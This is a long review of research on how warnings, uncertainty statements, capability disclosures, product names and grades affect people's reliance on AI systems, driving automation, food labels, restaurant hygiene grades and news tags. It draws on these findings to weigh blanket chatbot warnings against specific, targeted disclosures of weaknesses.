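In later experiments, people no longer saw the correct answers. Jones and colleagues report that people followed helpful AIs 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time when they received feedback. Without feedback, they followed helpful AIs 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time. They showed no sign of having worked out which AI was helpful, even after talking to it several times.

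Feedback does not guarantee quick learning either. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues received feedback after every question but still revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy too slowly. Their initial estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation.

People delegated more when they estimated that the AI was more accurate. They also carried their impression of the AI from one task to the next. Once the analysis accounted for that impression, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task did not help predict people's expectations. Someone who overestimated the assistant on the image questions would therefore tend to expect too much of its grammar.

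The simulated market for AI systems produced similar results. People who saw only the systems' names learned little about how many were bad, despite getting feedback on 30 decisions. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many.

Experience is therefore a poor substitute for disclosure when people cannot check an AI's answers. A programmer may find out within seconds that some code does not run, while a voter may learn that a deadline was wrong only after missing it. Capability disclosure gives such voters feedback from testers, who know the correct answers and can find out how often the AI is wrong.

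Disclosure may also help people learn faster from their own experience. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people with the descriptions improved their accuracy over the 30 items by an estimated 18 percentage points for reviews and 9 for birds. For reviews, they started out about as accurate as people who had the AI without the descriptions, so the descriptions apparently took time to become useful. This result was exploratory and needs a larger test.

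### Uncertainty stated in each answer

An AI can also disclose its limits by saying when it is unsure of an answer. Users then don't need to remember the AI's weak subjects or work out whether a question belongs to one. This method can also cover questions that nobody has tested the AI on.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, studied the effects of expressing uncertainty with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often, had less confidence in it, and gave more accurate answers themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference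 between the two effects could be due to chance, so these results do not establish that the first-person wording is better.

The rise in accuracy matters more than the fall in agreement, because a blanket warning could also make people agree less. But stated uncertainty can improve calibration only if the AI tends to express more of it when it is wrong. If the AI expresses doubt about correct answers and confidence in wrong ones, people who trust these statements will make worse decisions. A company would therefore need to check how well the AI's expressions of uncertainty match its errors before encouraging users to rely on them.

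Signals of uncertainty can also conflict. The skin-cancer AI that Ventura and colleagues used gave two scores for each image. One estimated the chance of melanoma, and the other rated how reliable that estimate was, based on whether the image was of a kind familiar to the AI. In one example, the AI scored the chance of melanoma at 98 out of 100 but the reliability at only 11. Users have to understand that the low reliability score means the melanoma score deserves little weight. All the participants saw both scores, so the experiment does not show whether the reliability score helped. Their trust in the predictions averaged 70 out of 100 and did not become better calibrated with practice.

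A statement of uncertainty appears with a particular answer and tells the user about that answer specifically. The reminder in the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues also appeared with each answer, but it was less specific because it followed every answer, right or wrong. Comparing this experiment with the medical one can't show what effect the extra detail had, because the tasks and wording were too different.

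To separate the two influences, researchers could give some people an AI that says "I'm not sure" only when it is unsure, and give others an AI that says it at random. If both AIs said it equally often, any difference in people's calibration would come from whether the warnings matched the AI's actual uncertainty.

The evidence that detail helps is stronger than the evidence that timing matters. In the worst market that Erlei and colleagues simulated, fuller information improved decisions even though its timing did not change. None of these experiments gave people the same specific information at different times. The introduction that described the skin-cancer AI's limitations had little effect, but its content was hard to use, so early timing may not have been the problem. The woodpecker description would make a better test. One group could read it once at the start, and another could see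 it beside every woodpecker. Comparing the groups would show how much worse people do when they have to remember the warning and recognise the bird themselves.

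## Experiments with cockpit, military and driving automation

A driver can't look up a car's weaknesses as it approaches a bend, so they have to rely on what they read or heard earlier. The experiments on AI left open whether specific information still helps when people have to remember it and recognise for themselves the situations where the automation is weak. Experiments on cars, and on the automated aids that pilots and soldiers use, help answer this.

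### Explaining why a machine makes mistakes

People often trust automation at first and lose faith when they see it fail. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found this in three studies of students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. With help from an automated aid, the students judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, showed a camouflaged soldier. They initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but distrusted it after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was reliable.

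Explaining why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust. Students who received an explanation trusted the aid and relied on it more. That is an improvement if the aid is good, but it also happened when the aid didn't deserve the trust. The explanation seems to have made students more forgiving of the aid without helping them judge whether it deserved their trust.

Users can know why a system makes errors without knowing where it is likely to make them. If a company explains that its chatbot invents references because it produces plausible text, users might excuse an invented reference more readily but be no better at spotting one. Knowing which kinds of reference the chatbot most often gets wrong would probably help them more.

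### Giving a machine a reliability figure

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested a simpler message that gave the reliability of a combat identification aid. Such aids help soldiers avoid firing on their own side by detecting transponders that friendly troops carry. If the aid detects no working transponder, it shows "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. The 24 participants used the aid in a simulated identification task at different levels of reliability, and half knew the level each time. Those who knew it adjusted their response bias (their general readiness to treat a target as hostile) more appropriately as the reliability changed.

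A single figure helped people decide how cautious to be overall, as signal detection theory would predict. That may be most of what they need when a machine does one job. Walliser and others found something similar in 2016 with automated target recognition on four unmanned aircraft. Participants who knew how often the system identified targets correctly used a more appropriate strategy and performed better.

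False reliability figures had little effect on behaviour. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people automation that was right 75% of the time and told each person it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Participants used it while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four in the other. Everyone received the message in the same form and at the same point, so only the number differed.

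People at first believed the number they had read. After the first day, the estimates of those who had read 90% no longer differed from the true figure, but those who had read 60% kept underestimating the automation until the end. Yet the groups differed little in how they used it, and use generally stayed the same or increased with experience.

A company that undersells its AI could therefore leave users with a lasting low opinion of it without making them any more careful. The figures may have had little effect on use because all three justified the same choice. A busy person may find help worth having whether it is right 60% or 90% of the time. Participants also had days to learn what the automation could do, and its reliability never changed. In the combat experiment it did change, so without a figure, people would have had to work out the reliability again at each new level.

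### Telling drivers where cruise control fails

An overall reliability figure does not show when a machine is weak. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied automation that is more reliable in some contexts than in others. They measured both how people scanned the system and whether they detected its failures. Scanning is a useful measure because it shows whether people are checking, which most experiments on AI warnings do not record.

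In 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave drivers this kind of information about adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. In *Effects of preliminary information about adaptive cruise control*, they divided 51 participants, chosen from 396 applicants, into three matched groups. One group read a correct description that covered all the potential failures. Another read an idealised description that left the failures out. The third read about the real failures and some others that never happened.

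Everyone then drove the same 56-kilometre stretch of motorway in a simulator three times over six weeks, with identical cruise control. They could also work on a visual side task whenever they felt able to. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, uses the amount of this task they completed as a measure of awareness, since a driver who expects trouble should ignore the task and watch the road.

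| Description of the cruise control | Trust over the three drives | Attention to the road |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers cut back on the side task when a known problem was likely |
| Problems left out | Fell steadily | Drivers cut back only after meeting a problem for the first time |
| Extra, invented problems | Started lower, then rose | Caution about the invented problems was already fading on the second drive |

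The correctly informed drivers watched the road more closely in situations where the system was weak, as calibrated reliance requires, and they did so before it had ever failed them. They had read the description beforehand and had to recognise those situations unaided. Specific information can therefore evidently work without being shown at the moment of decision, at least when it describes something as easy to recognise as a situation on the road.

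The experiment had only 17 drivers in each group, and the side task measures reliance only indirectly. No group read a general caution, such as "this system has limits and you must stay alert". Such a caution might have made drivers neglect the side task everywhere, but it would have been less likely to help them judge when to look up.

Drivers who read the idealised description, which left out the system's problems, ended with the lowest trust of the three groups, although all three used the same system and came to understand it about equally well. Drivers who knew about the failures beforehand did not lose trust when the failures happened. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has its own reason to disclose weaknesses they are likely to discover.

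In a follow-up study on real roads by Beggiato and colleagues, drivers tended to forget limitations of adaptive cruise control that they had read about but never encountered. The fifteen drivers, who had no experience with the system, read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust in the system and their understanding of it settled after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel.

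Forgetting an invented problem does no harm, but a driver can't tell it from a real, rare problem, because neither has happened yet. The dissertation concludes that more information is better in the long run and that cars should periodically remind drivers of limitations, for instance on the dashboard display. Neither study tested such reminders. They would have to be specific, because "stay alert" would not remind drivers of a forgotten fact about the sensors. Drivers could also become habituated to them, as they do to other warnings.

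### The same facts with a different emphasis

Two accurate documents can leave people with different beliefs. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, taught 90 drivers to use Cadillac's Super Cruise, which steers, accelerates and brakes on certain motorways. Super Cruise is at Level 2 on the scale engineers use for driving automation, which means the driver must watch the road all the time. The car counts as driving itself only from Level 3 upwards.

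The researchers hid the Cadillac badges and gave the system one of two invented names. Half the drivers learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility, and the other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed its abilities and how much work it saved. Both versions contained the same important safety facts and nothing false. The DriveAssist brochure showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive brochure showed a driver smiling with hands behind the head. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator sounded energetic until the section on limitations, then read it quickly in a flat voice.

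Each driver learned about the system from a brochure, a video or a demonstration on the road, then used it for about 35 minutes on a motorway in Maryland. All the differences in the table are statistically significant.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew before driving that lane markings must be visible | 96% | 76% |
| Knew after driving that the system does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
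| Knew after driving that it does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

After the training, all but two of the 90 drivers correctly answered a question about their role, which was to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Understanding this general caution did not stop people from believing that the car could do things it couldn't. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in the system in all eight possible collisions the researchers described, and in seven of 18 other situations. One of those seven was a tollbooth with a 10-mile-an-hour limit, which the system would not have slowed down for.

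It is harder to say whether the DriveAssist materials improved people's resolution or only made them more pessimistic. All 90 drivers knew before the drive that the system responds to vehicles in front, so the DriveAssist group knew more about the sides and rear without doubting what the system did well. But the AutonoDrive group tended to be more confident in all 18 driving situations, and Singer and Jenness note that this confidence was sometimes justified. With so many questions, some chance findings are also likely, though the consistent direction of the answers is reassuring.

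The behavioural results are weaker evidence of over-reliance than they look. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so driving that way 88% of the time is not misuse. When the system unexpectedly handed back control near the end of the first leg, 23% of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. The difference was not significant in the main analysis, which used a limit of four seconds. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take over, and some drivers may have been waiting for that.

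A German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, summarised by Singer and Jenness, provides stronger evidence that an introduction can affect safety. Drivers whose introductory materials promoted trust in a Level 3 system looked away from the road for longer, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash than drivers whose materials lowered trust. Level 3 systems let drivers stop watching the road, so some of that looking away was legitimate.

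Experience did not correct the mistaken beliefs in the Maryland study. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight bend rose from 27% before the drive to 62% after it. The AutonoDrive group became more confident that the system could cope with heavy rain and snow, although every session took place in dry daylight. In the cruise control experiment, by contrast, drivers experienced the failures and their beliefs became more accurate. Singer and Jenness suggest that the Maryland participants generalised from a pleasant, uneventful drive.

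Drivers rated the demonstration more useful than the video for learning to switch the system on, but it had drawbacks. Those who had seen it kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the brochure and 49% for the video, and they were the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds. Only 70% of them knew that the car has to be on a suitable motorway before it will steer, compared with 97% of the others. Watching someone use a system successfully may be better at convincing people that it works than at teaching them the conditions it needs.

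Some results for the three kinds of training differ between two analyses of the experiment. The 2020 report found no significant differences between the kinds of training in people's expectations about collisions before the drive, but found one after it. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis, found differences before the drive but not after it. Both analyses found the effect of emphasis.

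### The name "Autopilot"

A product name is even shorter than a one-line warning, and people see it every time they use the product. Like a persona description, it can imply a general level of competence. The best-known case is Tesla's "Autopilot", which was a Level 2 system when Teoh (2020) reported on a survey about such systems in *What's in a name?* The 2018 telephone survey asked 2,005 American drivers which activities would be safe while various Level 2 systems were operating. According to Singer and Jenness, people were more likely to consider other activities safe with a system called Autopilot than with systems given the four other names.

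The survey measured what people believed, not how they drove. By 2018 many people had heard a lot about Tesla, so some of their answers may reflect its reputation rather than the word itself. Invented names avoid that problem, but Singer and Jenness changed the text, pictures and tone of voice along with the name, and they acknowledge that they can't say how much the name contributed. They point out that 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name exaggerated the system's abilities, yet the group as a whole still overestimated them. A name might therefore influence even people who think it exaggerates, or the overestimates may have come mainly from the other 58%.

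Calling a driving system "Autopilot" illustrates the risk of a comparison that relies on the audience's knowledge. Pilots know that an aircraft's autopilot needs supervision, but many drivers may not. American investigators cited over-reliance on the system in a fatal crash. Christopher Hart, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, worried afterward that drivers might conclude from the name that they "need not pay any attention to the driving task".

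California eventually forced Tesla to change its marketing. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the California Department of Motor Vehicles describes the case it brought against Tesla's licences in November 2023. From May 2021 Tesla had advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and claimed that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars could not drive themselves. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both names misleading. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling, which called the naming part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

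The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. In December 2025 the department accepted the findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had avoided the suspension by ceasing to use the name in its Californian marketing. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

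The ruling establishes that the names were misleading under Californian law. It doesn't show how many drivers relied too much on the cars because of the names, or that the new wording works better. Like "check important info" for chatbot users, "Supervised" is an instruction that applies at all times and doesn't indicate where the car is likely to fail. The Maryland experiment suggests that drivers can understand their duty to supervise and still misjudge what the car can do.

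Official categories of driving automation may not help people understand what a system can do. Research by Seppelt and others in 2019 suggests that ordinary people can mainly distinguish the lowest and highest levels on the engineers' scale, and other work indicates that they group the levels into fewer, broader categories. A finer scale helps people distinguish systems more precisely only if they can remember what the levels mean.

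### How far these results apply to chatbots

Cruise control is close to a best case for capability disclosure because it does one job, and a short description could cover every failure that drivers would meet in the simulator. Nobody could write a complete list of failures for a chatbot, but describing a few important weaknesses is still possible. The experiment gives some reason to expect that users would act on such a description if they could recognise the weak cases as easily as drivers recognise a road situation. Users could probably recognise questions about voting deadlines, but not questions on which the chatbot had little training data, because they can't see that data.

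Drivers also learn about many failures immediately, because the car in front gets closer if cruise control doesn't brake. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, so their situation is more like the uneventful drive in Maryland. Just as driving without problems in sunshine raised people's confidence about snow, a series of good answers on familiar subjects could raise a user's confidence about voting rules.

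The advice to supervise at all times suits a car better than a chatbot. The driver is already sitting there, and a crash is so harmful that watching the road is worth the effort even if the system almost never fails. Checking a drug dose from a chatbot is also worth the effort, but checking every film recommendation would waste time.

Participants in these experiments also received far more preparation than most users of any product. The researchers in Maryland made sure that everyone went through the training. Singer and Jenness recount that researchers who visited dealers for six car brands around Boston found many salespeople described safety-critical systems inadequately or wrongly. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2026) warns that drivers may understand their role poorly, though almost none of the trained drivers did. It treats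 education as only one way to promote appropriate use. Another is the design of the system. For example, Super Cruise uses a camera to check that the driver is facing the road and sounds an alarm if not, which works even for someone who has read nothing about the system.

Forgetting is probably at least as much of a problem with chatbots. A person who reads in January that a chatbot is bad at election rules may have no reason to think about it until November. A reminder triggered by the subject, like the TurboVote pop-up, would not depend on the user's memory. Cars could likewise warn drivers as they approach faded lane markings. Researchers could test this in a simulator by giving all drivers the same description and, some weeks later, reminding only half of them just before a problem they had read about but not yet encountered.

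## Warnings and grades on food, restaurants and news

Food companies, restaurants and social networks also have to choose between simple and detailed messages, and researchers have studied the results for decades. Some of these studies took place in real shops, where people could ignore the messages. They are a useful check on the AI experiments, whose participants mostly read what the researchers showed them.

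### The stages a warning must pass

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a warning as a message that travels from a source, through a channel such as a label, to a person who has to notice it, understand it, believe it and feel motivated enough to act. If the process stops at one stage, the later ones don't happen. A later version of the model, in Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue*, splits noticing into separate stages for catching people's attention and holding it.

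If people must get through five stages to act on a warning, and 80% of those who reach each stage get through it, only about a third will act on the warning (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning contain a signal word such as "CAUTION", the hazard, its consequences and a way to avoid them. Each should be explicit. "Severe lung injury can result" is better than "You could be injured", and an instruction to wear protective equipment should name the equipment.

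By these standards, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." is a weak warning. It leaves out what kind of mistake to expect, what might happen as a result and how to check. A fuller warning about voting might read: "This chatbot often gives outdated voting deadlines, so you could miss your chance to vote. Check with your election office."

That version has 18 words, which may be too many. Andrews (2011) reports in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter of a guide published by the US Food and Drug Administration, that people understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones. They also understand specific information better than general advice such as "consult your doctor", but Andrews advises against lengthening a disclosure to make it specific. "Voting deadlines here may be out of date" has eight words and keeps the most useful part. At least for comprehension,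 this research supports using a short, targeted warning rather than a blanket warning or a long document.

Wogalter and colleagues conclude that warnings work best when they are close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were working with.

### Where the effects shrink

In 2004 Argo and Main combined the results of more than 44 studies of warnings. According to Andrews, they found that vivid design and placing the warning on the product increased attention, but none of the factors they examined changed comprehension. People paid less attention to warnings on familiar products but were more likely to comply with them. A company therefore can't judge a warning only by how many users notice it.

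A larger meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), combined 243 results from 66 articles. The table gives the average correlation between a warning and each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Stage | Warnings to use less or stop | Warnings to use a product safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
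| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Warnings to use less or stop accounted for about 14% of the variation in comprehension (the square of the correlation) but only 3% in behaviour. Warnings about safe use also had weaker effects on judgement than on attention, yet they accounted for about 15% of the variation in behaviour. A likely reason is that people can put on gloves and still use a cleaning product, but heeding a cigarette warning means giving up something they enjoy.

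"Check important info" is a warning about safe use, so this pattern is mildly encouraging for AI companies. But checking takes time, so the warning may feel much like advice to stop using the chatbot if the user is in a hurry.

Grummon and Hall (2020), in *Sugary drink warnings*, found a similar decline in a meta-analysis of 23 experiments with 16,241 people. The warnings had a large effect on whether people noticed a label (*d* = 0.83) and on how much they thought about health (0.65). The effect was smaller on imaginary purchases (−0.32) and smaller still on real purchases (−0.17). The comparison is rough because different experiments measured different outcomes, and only four measured real purchases.

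Warnings seemed to work better when they named the harm. Warnings about health effects, such as obesity, reduced imaginary purchases by *d* = 0.35, compared with 0.18 for warnings that a drink was high in sugar. But only two experiments tested the sugar warnings, and nobody could make the same comparison for real purchases. In the sycophancy experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, adding a sentence about consequences made almost no difference to people's judgements.

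### Habituation

Every experiment that Grummon and Hall reviewed showed people the warnings in a single session, so none could measure whether the warnings still worked after people had seen them on many bottles.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they repeatedly viewed computer security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a second experiment, people spent three weeks installing apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app wanted. By the end, they heeded the standard warnings much less. In both experiments, the decline was smaller for warnings that kept changing their appearance.

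The warning under a chatbot's answers seems easy to ignore, because its wording and position never change and usually nothing bad follows. Andrews lists false alarms and the absence of immediate harm among the reasons people become desensitised to warnings. *Warning* (2026) adds that people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare outcomes, and that the behaviour a warning discourages is often rewarding. Not checking an answer is rewarding because it saves time and seldom causes visible harm.

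People who have grown used to one warning may still respond to others. Main and Darke (2020), in *Crying Wolf or Ever Vigilant*, varied the number and strength of the warnings people saw, then showed them a warning for a different product. The earlier warnings made people more responsive to the new one, apparently by putting them in a self-protective frame of mind. Users who have seen "AI can make mistakes" for years may therefore still pay attention to a new warning about voting deadlines.

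Companies could also rotate their warnings. *Effectiveness of Text-Only E-Cigarette Warnings*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 22,549 participants, examined warnings about health harms as well as the single addiction warning that American law requires. According to UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions*, the researchers recommend several rotating warnings because tobacco products can cause more than one harm. A chatbot could alternate between short warnings about invented references, drug doses and voting deadlines. Each warning would stay short and specific, but someone asking about a voting deadline might see the one about references unless the chatbot matched the warning to the subject of the question.

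### Grades and numbers on food

Front-of-pack food labels allow a direct comparison of coarse and detailed formats. In 2016 the French authorities had to choose between four labels and asked researchers to test them all in supermarkets. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*.

Two of the labels gave each product a single overall rating. Nutri-Score used grades from A to E, coloured from green to dark orange, and SENS used four coloured categories with advice on how often or how much to eat. The other two labels listed the amounts of energy, fat, sugars and salt in a suggested portion. Nutri-Repère showed these amounts with plain blue bars, while Nutri-Couleurs coloured each one red, amber or green.

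Interviewers asked shoppers whether they had noticed any labels, then asked them to rank three similar products by nutritional quality. Before the trial, shoppers ranked the products using the panel on the back of the pack. During the trial, shoppers in shops with labels used the label on the front.

| Label | Noticed by | Correct rankings before the trial | Correct rankings during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
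| Nutri-Score (single grade) | 48% | 56% | 89% |
| SENS (single category) | 46% | 65% | 79% |
| Nutri-Couleurs (coloured numbers) | 31% | 61% | 28% |
| Nutri-Repère (plain numbers) | 37% | 61% | 21% |
| No front label | – | 55% | 52% |

Guessing would produce the right order one time in six, or 17%, so people who used Nutri-Repère did little better than chance. Most people ranked the products correctly from the back panel, which also has many numbers, so the amount of detail can't fully explain the poor result. The numerical front labels may have been harder to use because they gave amounts per suggested portion, and portions can differ between products.

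The test also favoured Nutri-Score. Dubois and colleagues defined the correct order with the British scoring system from which Nutri-Score was adapted, so shoppers could almost read the answer off the pack. A good grade is meant to make the answer that easy to find, but it works only if users care about the same things as its designers. Someone on a low-salt diet needs to know how much salt a product contains, which a B doesn't show. An overall grade for a chatbot would be similarly unhelpful to someone who mainly asks questions in Spanish, if the chatbot does worse in Spanish.

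### From the laboratory to the supermarket

The trial covered 60 supermarkets, 20 of which had no new labels. Staff put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 kinds of bread, pastries, canned meals and fresh prepared food. Dubois and colleagues compared what loyalty-card holders bought in the later weeks of the trial with what they had bought a year earlier.

Nutri-Score increased purchases of the most nutritious third of products by 14% but had no significant effect on purchases of the rest. The average nutritional score of the labelled food in people's baskets improved by only 2.5%, or a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant.

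Shoppers' ability to rank products poorly predicted what they bought. SENS made ranking easier but had essentially no beneficial effect on purchases. Nutri-Couleurs made ranking harder, yet its effect on purchases was second only to Nutri-Score's. It increased purchases of the most nutritious products by 8%, a borderline result. The difference between those two labels was not significant, so the trial does not establish that a single grade changes shopping more than coloured numbers do. Nutri-Score did significantly better than both SENS and Nutri-Repère. Plain numbers also did poorly in two experiments covered by the review *Impact of Five Types of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels on Consumer Behavior*, where they were the only format that warning labels beat.

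In an earlier laboratory experiment, the same labels had effects that were on average 17 times as large as those in the supermarkets. Crosetto and others asked people to shop from a paper catalogue of 290 products, then again from the same catalogue with labels added. The effects were this much larger even though participants had to buy some of what they chose.

Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons. The people in the laboratory had seen the catalogue without labels only minutes earlier, which made the labels stand out. Every product in the laboratory had a label, whereas some manufacturers stayed out of the supermarket trial. The laboratory participants also knew researchers were watching, and their interest had no time to fade, as it might over weeks of ordinary shopping.

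Most experiments on AI warnings and capability disclosure resemble the catalogue more than the supermarket. Their effects will probably be smaller in everyday use, though not necessarily 17 times smaller, because the gap could be quite different for AI. The order of the formats may be more reliable than the size of their effects, since Nutri-Score came first and Nutri-Couleurs second in both settings, though the other two labels changed places.

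The benefits of Nutri-Score also depended on how much the products differed. It worked best for fresh prepared foods, whose nutritional quality varied most, and had no detectable effect for bread, whose quality varied least. This is weak evidence of a general rule because it covers only four types of food, but details about an AI's performance should likewise help more when that performance varies more between tasks.

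### Grades and blanket warnings

A shopper can use Nutri-Score to choose between two pizzas because one may have a B and the other a D. If both carried the words "Food can be unhealthy", the label would not help the shopper choose. The success of Nutri-Score is therefore weak evidence for blanket AI warnings, even though both are simple.

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures this difference in bits. A message that is the same on every option carries zero bits about which one to choose. A grade with five equally common levels carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, slightly more than the answers to two yes-or-no questions.

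A warning can still help people choose if some options don't have it. A warning on every sugary drink distinguishes those drinks from water, and "AI can make mistakes" could similarly remind a voter that they could use the election office's website instead.

People seem to respond to such contrasts. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and others that presented human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either a person or an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles.

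A single grade for a whole chatbot could help people choose a chatbot, but not decide which tasks to give it. The accuracy scores in Erlei and colleagues' simulated market had the same limit. For deciding which tasks to give a chatbot, the closest equivalent to Nutri-Score would be a grade for each kind of task, perhaps an A for proofreading and a D for questions about voting rules. These grades would be a very short form of capability disclosure.

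### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of a simple disclosure that works. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. In 2003 the economists Jin and Leslie reported that restaurants' inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illnesses fell by an estimated figure of about 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, often after debates in which supporters cited that figure.

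Later evidence casts doubt on the figure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. It showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades appeared. Illness then fell sharply across Southern California, including in counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found the same apparent effect. Correcting a flaw in the statistical model also removed the effect in Los Angeles.

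Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding in a reply, but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant when they compared it with the rest of Southern California. That comparison is fairer because the whole region had the outbreak. The grades may still have prevented some illness. Ho and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their paper that better methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions.

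Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and customers. If these are right, a grade can influence the supplier as well as the customer. A company whose chatbot received a public D for voting questions would have more reason to connect it to official data, which would help even users who never saw the grade.

However, higher inspection scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner, because inspectors may become more generous once a grade depends on their marks. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found problems with the design of letter grades and how officials applied them. In New York, inspectors' scoring varied so much that the grades were unreliable. Grades for AI would also be unreliable if they came from tests that did not resemble real use, and that uncertainty would be harder to see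 in a letter grade than in a detailed report.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp, tested a grade-like score and a targeted warning on the same restaurants. Posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the site reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. The researchers then added an alert only for the low scorers, and intentions fell by a further 9%. The alert used the same threshold as before, so it told people little they couldn't have learned from the score. Its extra effect probably came from being easier to notice and interpret. Restaurants that received an alert also became less likely to get a second one.

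An AI company could likewise publish error rates for many subjects and show alerts only for the worst.

### Tags on false headlines

The closest comparison of a general warning with a more specific message comes from research on false news. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) gave some participants a general warning about misleading information on social media. Others saw the tag "Disputed" or "Rated false" on particular false headlines. Both the warning and the tags modestly reduced how accurate people thought false headlines were, and "Rated false" worked better than "Disputed". Unlike the tags, the general warning also made people doubt true headlines.

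This is what signal detection theory would predict, although the simple warning in *Fakes of Varying Shades* did not have the same drawback.

The tags, like the correction in the economics experiments by Spearing and colleagues, required someone to already know what was false. An AI company can realistically warn only that answers of a certain kind are often wrong, which is less informative than "Rated false". Mitrevska and colleagues note that the effects of credibility warnings also depend on their wording and on whether people trust the source.

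### What an incomplete list implies

In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people judge the headlines without warnings to be more accurate. People seem to have assumed that someone had checked the untagged headlines and found nothing wrong. Clayton and colleagues found no such effect.

The same thing could happen with a list of an AI's weaknesses, which can never be complete. If a chatbot's maker warns about drug doses and invented references but doesn't mention voting rules, users may conclude that its answers about voting are safe.

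It is reasonable to trust a chatbot somewhat more on subjects that are not on its maker's list of weak ones. Suppose a chatbot is weak on 20 of the 100 subjects people ask it about. Its maker tests 60 typical subjects, finds 12 weak ones and lists them. Eight of the 88 unlisted subjects are weak, so the chance that an unlisted subject is weak has fallen from 20% to about 9%. People who assume that the maker tested every subject would wrongly conclude that the chance is zero.

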